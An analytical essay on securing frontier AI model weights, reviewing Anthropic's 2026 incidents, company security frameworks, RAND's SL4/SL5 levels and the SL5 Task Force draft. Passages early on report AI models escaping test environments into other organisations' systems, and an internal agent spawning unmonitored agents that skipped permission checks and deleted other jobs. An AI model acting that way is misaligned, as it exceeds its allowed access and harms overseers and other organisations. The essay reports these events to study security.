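The Attack Surface AI essay cites three lapses at Anthropic as evidence of low baseline security. In March 2026, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its programme for providing the model to selected organisations.

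None of the three incidents was a reported theft of weights, and the first two provide little evidence about whether a theft would succeed. A content system doesn't need to hold weights, and source code is small enough to be included in a public release by mistake, which is hardly possible with a file of several terabytes. But both incidents show that Anthropic's staff make configuration and release errors, and a similar error could leave a copy of the weights somewhere it shouldn't be.

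The contractor case is more informative. Anthropic's August report probably describes the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said no one had accessed the weights.

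An API key lets its holder query a model but not copy it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought the main worry was distillation. The incident also matters for weight security because Anthropic took about two weeks to detect it, though it responded quickly once it knew. In that time, a thief could copy two terabytes at about 13 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold its weights more closely than a supplier's platform, so it would probably notice a theft of weights sooner.

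The same report disclosed a longer failure, in which the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback suppliers from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of people with that access at roughly 50,000. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log that would have recorded what they missed. These filters guard against misuse and don't protect weights, but a list of security controls can be wrong in the same way. An outsider reviewing Anthropic's published safeguards during those months would have counted the filters as working, and Anthropic apparently did too.

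In July, AI models got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and that days later OpenAI revealed its own models were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a US congressman, listed questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including whether these three incidents were the only ones.

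No one stole weights in these cases either, but they still bear on theft. Anthropic's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and such a connection can carry stolen data as well as an attack. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reportedly involved the same outside testing company, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Rating each company's security separately can hide a weakness they all share.

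The incident closest to the insider problem caused the least visible harm. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents, also unmonitored, that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

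An employee, or someone using an employee's account, could have worked on that cluster with as little oversight, and a careful thief wouldn't have deleted anything. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. It acknowledged in its August report that its monitoring of AI use still didn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters. By the end of that month, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

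## Do the companies plan to stop state actors, and could one do so alone?

In 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, the leading AI companies' plans for powerful AI aimed only for SL3 or SL4. Anthropic was an exception in its stated plans, which promised that its next security standard would stop state actors. In February 2026 it turned that promise into a recommendation for the whole industry, because it thought no company could afford such security alone. A company probably couldn't afford to operate at SL5 alone, but whether it could afford to prepare for SL5 is less clear.

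### The case for preparing early

Stein-Perlman made his case in *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights*, a 2025 post on AI Lab Watch. He thinks companies will need SL5 by the time they have "10x AI", meaning AI that helps an AI company as much as making its employees ten times faster would. He estimated that such AI would speed up overall AI progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour.

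Suppose a company builds 10x AI six months before anyone else and wants to spend those months making it safe. If a state stole the weights in the first week and used the model to triple the pace of its own research, it would make a year's progress in four months. The company would then have to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Stein-Perlman concluded that a developer can't prioritise safety much if others can immediately steal such a model.

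The threefold figure assumes that the thief has roughly as much computing power as the company. A state with much less would gain less from the theft, and the company might keep part of its lead. One argument against better security is that it would make a race between states worse, because winning is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model. But without it, several states would get the model almost at once, which Stein-Perlman wants to avoid.

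He wrote that strong security wasn't yet necessary, but that a company can't switch it on at will, because getting ready in less than a couple of years is probably prohibitively expensive. He therefore argued that companies should build the ability to turn on SL5 quickly, starting with work that AI won't soon be able to speed up. He was passing on impressions from security people and said he didn't know the details. RAND had made a similar point in 2024, when it called for investments "starting today" if AI was going to improve rapidly.

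He expected SL5 to slow a company's development and make it less competitive, so he thought adopting it would take coordination and did not ask any company to do so alone. In the meantime, he wanted each company to say what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, admit when it fell short, and call for all developers to improve together.

### What the companies planned in 2025

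Stein-Perlman reviewed three safety frameworks. All three included a clause that let the company do less if its rivals did less.

| Company | Strongest planned security | When it would apply | When the company might do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About SL4, as a recommendation | Humans are basically out of the loop in AI research | Other developers don't adopt similar protections |
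| OpenAI | A "Critical" standard that it had yet to define | AI can improve itself without human researchers | A rival has a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | A standard (ASL-4) that would stop state-level theft, with details to follow | AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | A rival reaches the same capability without equivalent safeguards |

Only Anthropic promised to stop state actors. AI Lab Watch thought the promise sounded great but was no better than "trust us" without a fuller plan. AI Lab Watch pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than Nobel laureates by 2027, and that the company didn't seem on track to have security that could stop state actors by then.

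OpenAI's strictest standard might not apply to 10x AI. One trigger was AI that delivers a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and keeps this up for several months, but Stein-Perlman expected only about a threefold speedup from 10x AI. The other trigger was a superhuman AI research scientist, which 10x AI might or might not be.

The clauses about rivals also differed in how strict they were. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had gone ahead without comparable ones, announce the change, and remain better protected than that rival. DeepMind said only that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating the danger, its own contribution would be small. This makes sense for a company whose rivals have equally capable models with weaker protection,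 since a thief could take theirs instead, but not for the company with the best model.

### Anthropic moves SL4 to the industry column

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, the company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

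Anthropic includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry rather than in its own plans. In version 3.4, from July, it recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers make a strong case that stolen weights won't significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including people "backed by top-tier states". It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. It also recommends precautions against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, although its own current standard leaves out many insiders. Its own plans list ambitious research projects on security and comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development.

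Anthropic said it made the change partly because, if it paused to build better defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests gave ambiguous results and governments moved slowly. It could have defined its higher standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

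Stein-Perlman had already accepted much of this argument. Under the new policy, Anthropic does part of what he asked for: it publishes what it thinks the industry needs and has promised to report where it falls short. But he expected a company answering honestly to say that 10x AI needs SL5, and Anthropic said SL4.

Two researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They said the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a capability threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They preferred an honest policy to promises that the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that the old promises had always been conditional, because of the clause about rivals. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if others lagged, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens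 them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

They still objected that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals. They added that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much more critical. He argued that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough. He also objected that Anthropic decides for itself whether its case for safety is strong and can change the policy whenever it wants. GovAI's researchers might reply that this was also true of the old policy.

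Anthropic has made two commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development or deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match their overall level of protection. Mowshowitz observed that neither commitment covers the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safety measures.

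Anthropic's commitment to slow down when in the lead also depends on security, because it lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and a theft could suddenly end that lead. This is Stein-Perlman's original worry, applied to a company that has promised to use its lead for safety.

### Is SL4 the right level?

Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" to show how hard the higher levels are. It correctly said that the statement was about SL5. But Anthropic now recommends SL4, so the quotation doesn't explain why it can't commit to SL4 on its own.

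The quotation is more relevant to Anthropic's earlier promise. The company had said that ASL-4 would protect against "state-level adversaries", without excluding the operations that a state cares about most. Keeping that promise in full might have required SL5. If so, Anthropic now recommends a lower target for the whole industry than it once set for itself. SL4 may still be too much for one company, since confidential computing, one of SL4's main requirements, wasn't ready for production in 2024, but that would need a separate argument.

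SL4 also looks too low for the danger Anthropic describes. By RAND's definition, it should stop a leading state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones. Anthropic's recommendation concerns AI that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, and a state might well make stealing such a model a top priority. GovAI's researchers described SL4 simply as protection against state-level adversaries, which omits the exception for top-priority operations.

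Anthropic wrote that security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and that members of the regime needn't treat each other as threats. If an agreement covered the US and China, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. Without one, Anthropic's reasoning seems to imply a need for security closer to SL5.

### How near is 10x AI?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a rough guide. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Stein-Perlman expected 10x AI to triple that pace, so Anthropic would normally reach the threshold before it has 10x AI.

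A change in July 2026 makes this less certain. Anthropic clarified that it won't count a speedup from AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress without AI fell to half its fastest past rate, an AI that tripled it would bring it to only one and a half times that past rate, short of a doubling. Anthropic could then have 10x AI without crossing this part of its threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier and lower threshold, fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. Mowshowitz quoted two AI models' guesses at how much Opus 4.6 would speed up AI progress, about 9 percent and about 30 percent, and said he would bet on a larger speedup. These estimates are weak evidence, and they concern a model that is now ten months old.

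Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives a more useful forecast. It says the company's systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is weeks away as of December 2026. That is the early end of what Anthropic considers plausible, so 10x AI may take longer, but a company that needs a couple of years to prepare for SL5 has little or no time to spare.

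According to the roadmap, Anthropic had started two "moonshot" security projects by April 2026. One is on "provable inference", which presumably means ways to prove that a server's output comes from running the model and doesn't hide stolen data. The other is a mock secure research environment. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of this work from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could speed up general hardening of its systems.

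This was a reasonable choice, since a company that criminals can still break into gains little from a half-finished defence against states. But Anthropic's target date for the hardening is July 2027, which may be after the AI it is preparing for arrives. These are also public goals rather than firm commitments. After initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks, which are central to SL5, would be feasible within one to two years.

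### What SL5 would take

The most detailed public plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. If AI automates research in early 2027, they will be ready one to three years late.

In their design, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. No code runs in an enclave until someone has tested and signed it. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. For bigger transfers, staff would have to carry encrypted drives between sites. This would rule out the usual ways of training one model across several distant data centres. As a speculative alternative, the draft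 suggests moving each day's training updates by drive.

Much of this would take years, because companies would have to build special facilities and persuade chipmakers to change future designs. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor in the host machine, and commercial chipmakers' threat models don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to protect its own memory, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

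Some problems have no known solution. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a capable state. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. A company could therefore follow the whole draft and still be exposed to sabotage.

The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but notes that this doesn't imply their endorsement. At least some of the people who would have to implement SL5 are helping to design it. This is more involvement than the companies' frameworks would suggest, but it doesn't commit either company to implementing SL5.

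In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed that the US government lead the work over two to three years. He thought a highly secure AI data centre was unlikely without government support. The government would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These sites could also protect a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, US intelligence and military cyber agencies would test the defences of important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't replicate.

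Nevo argued that companies won't invest enough on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind one that doesn't. Like Stein-Perlman, he wanted to create the option of SL5, and he argued that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That claim is mostly true of government research and buildings but less true inside a company, where Anthropic's postponed projects show that even preparation competes for scarce staff.

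### Is SL5 worth the cost?

Some people with security experience think that state-proof security doesn't exist. They expect companies to reject the measures needed to stop states, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argued against this kind of pessimism in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agreed that stopping capable states is very hard and that a company acting alone would be slowed down a lot. But he thought that protecting weights, as opposed to every research secret, was a realistic goal, for much the same reasons as RAND.

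He also pointed out that countries have kept nuclear weapons from thieves, and that companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys on which much of the internet relies. These examples show that extreme security is possible for a few very valuable things, but they are less convincing for a model that serves customers from many data centres at once. Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this problem by designing their network for training and internal use. A company could keep its most capable model there and sell weaker ones, but it would give up the income from selling its best.

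SL5 could serve Stein-Perlman's purpose even if it only delayed a theft. If a company has a six-month lead, a six-month delay preserves most of the benefit.

The harm to safety research may be a more serious objection. Much of this research requires broad access to the most capable models, which strong security restricts. Under the SL5 draft, researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to work inside the enclaves, where they couldn't run new code until it had been approved.

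Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on how quickly a thief could steal the model without it. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and strict security halves the speed of its safety research. It would still get three months' worth of work done. If weaker security would let a state steal the model after one month, strict security is clearly better. If the theft would take four months even with weaker security, the company would get more safety work done without strict security.

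A company could lower these costs by starting early. Brundage suggested that governments and donors pay for shared tools, such as confidential computing and secure interfaces for staff. A single company could develop and publish some of these tools, press chipmakers for better hardware, and test isolated research with a small team. But it may need government intelligence about its own employees to keep out a capable state's spies, and it couldn't get that alone.
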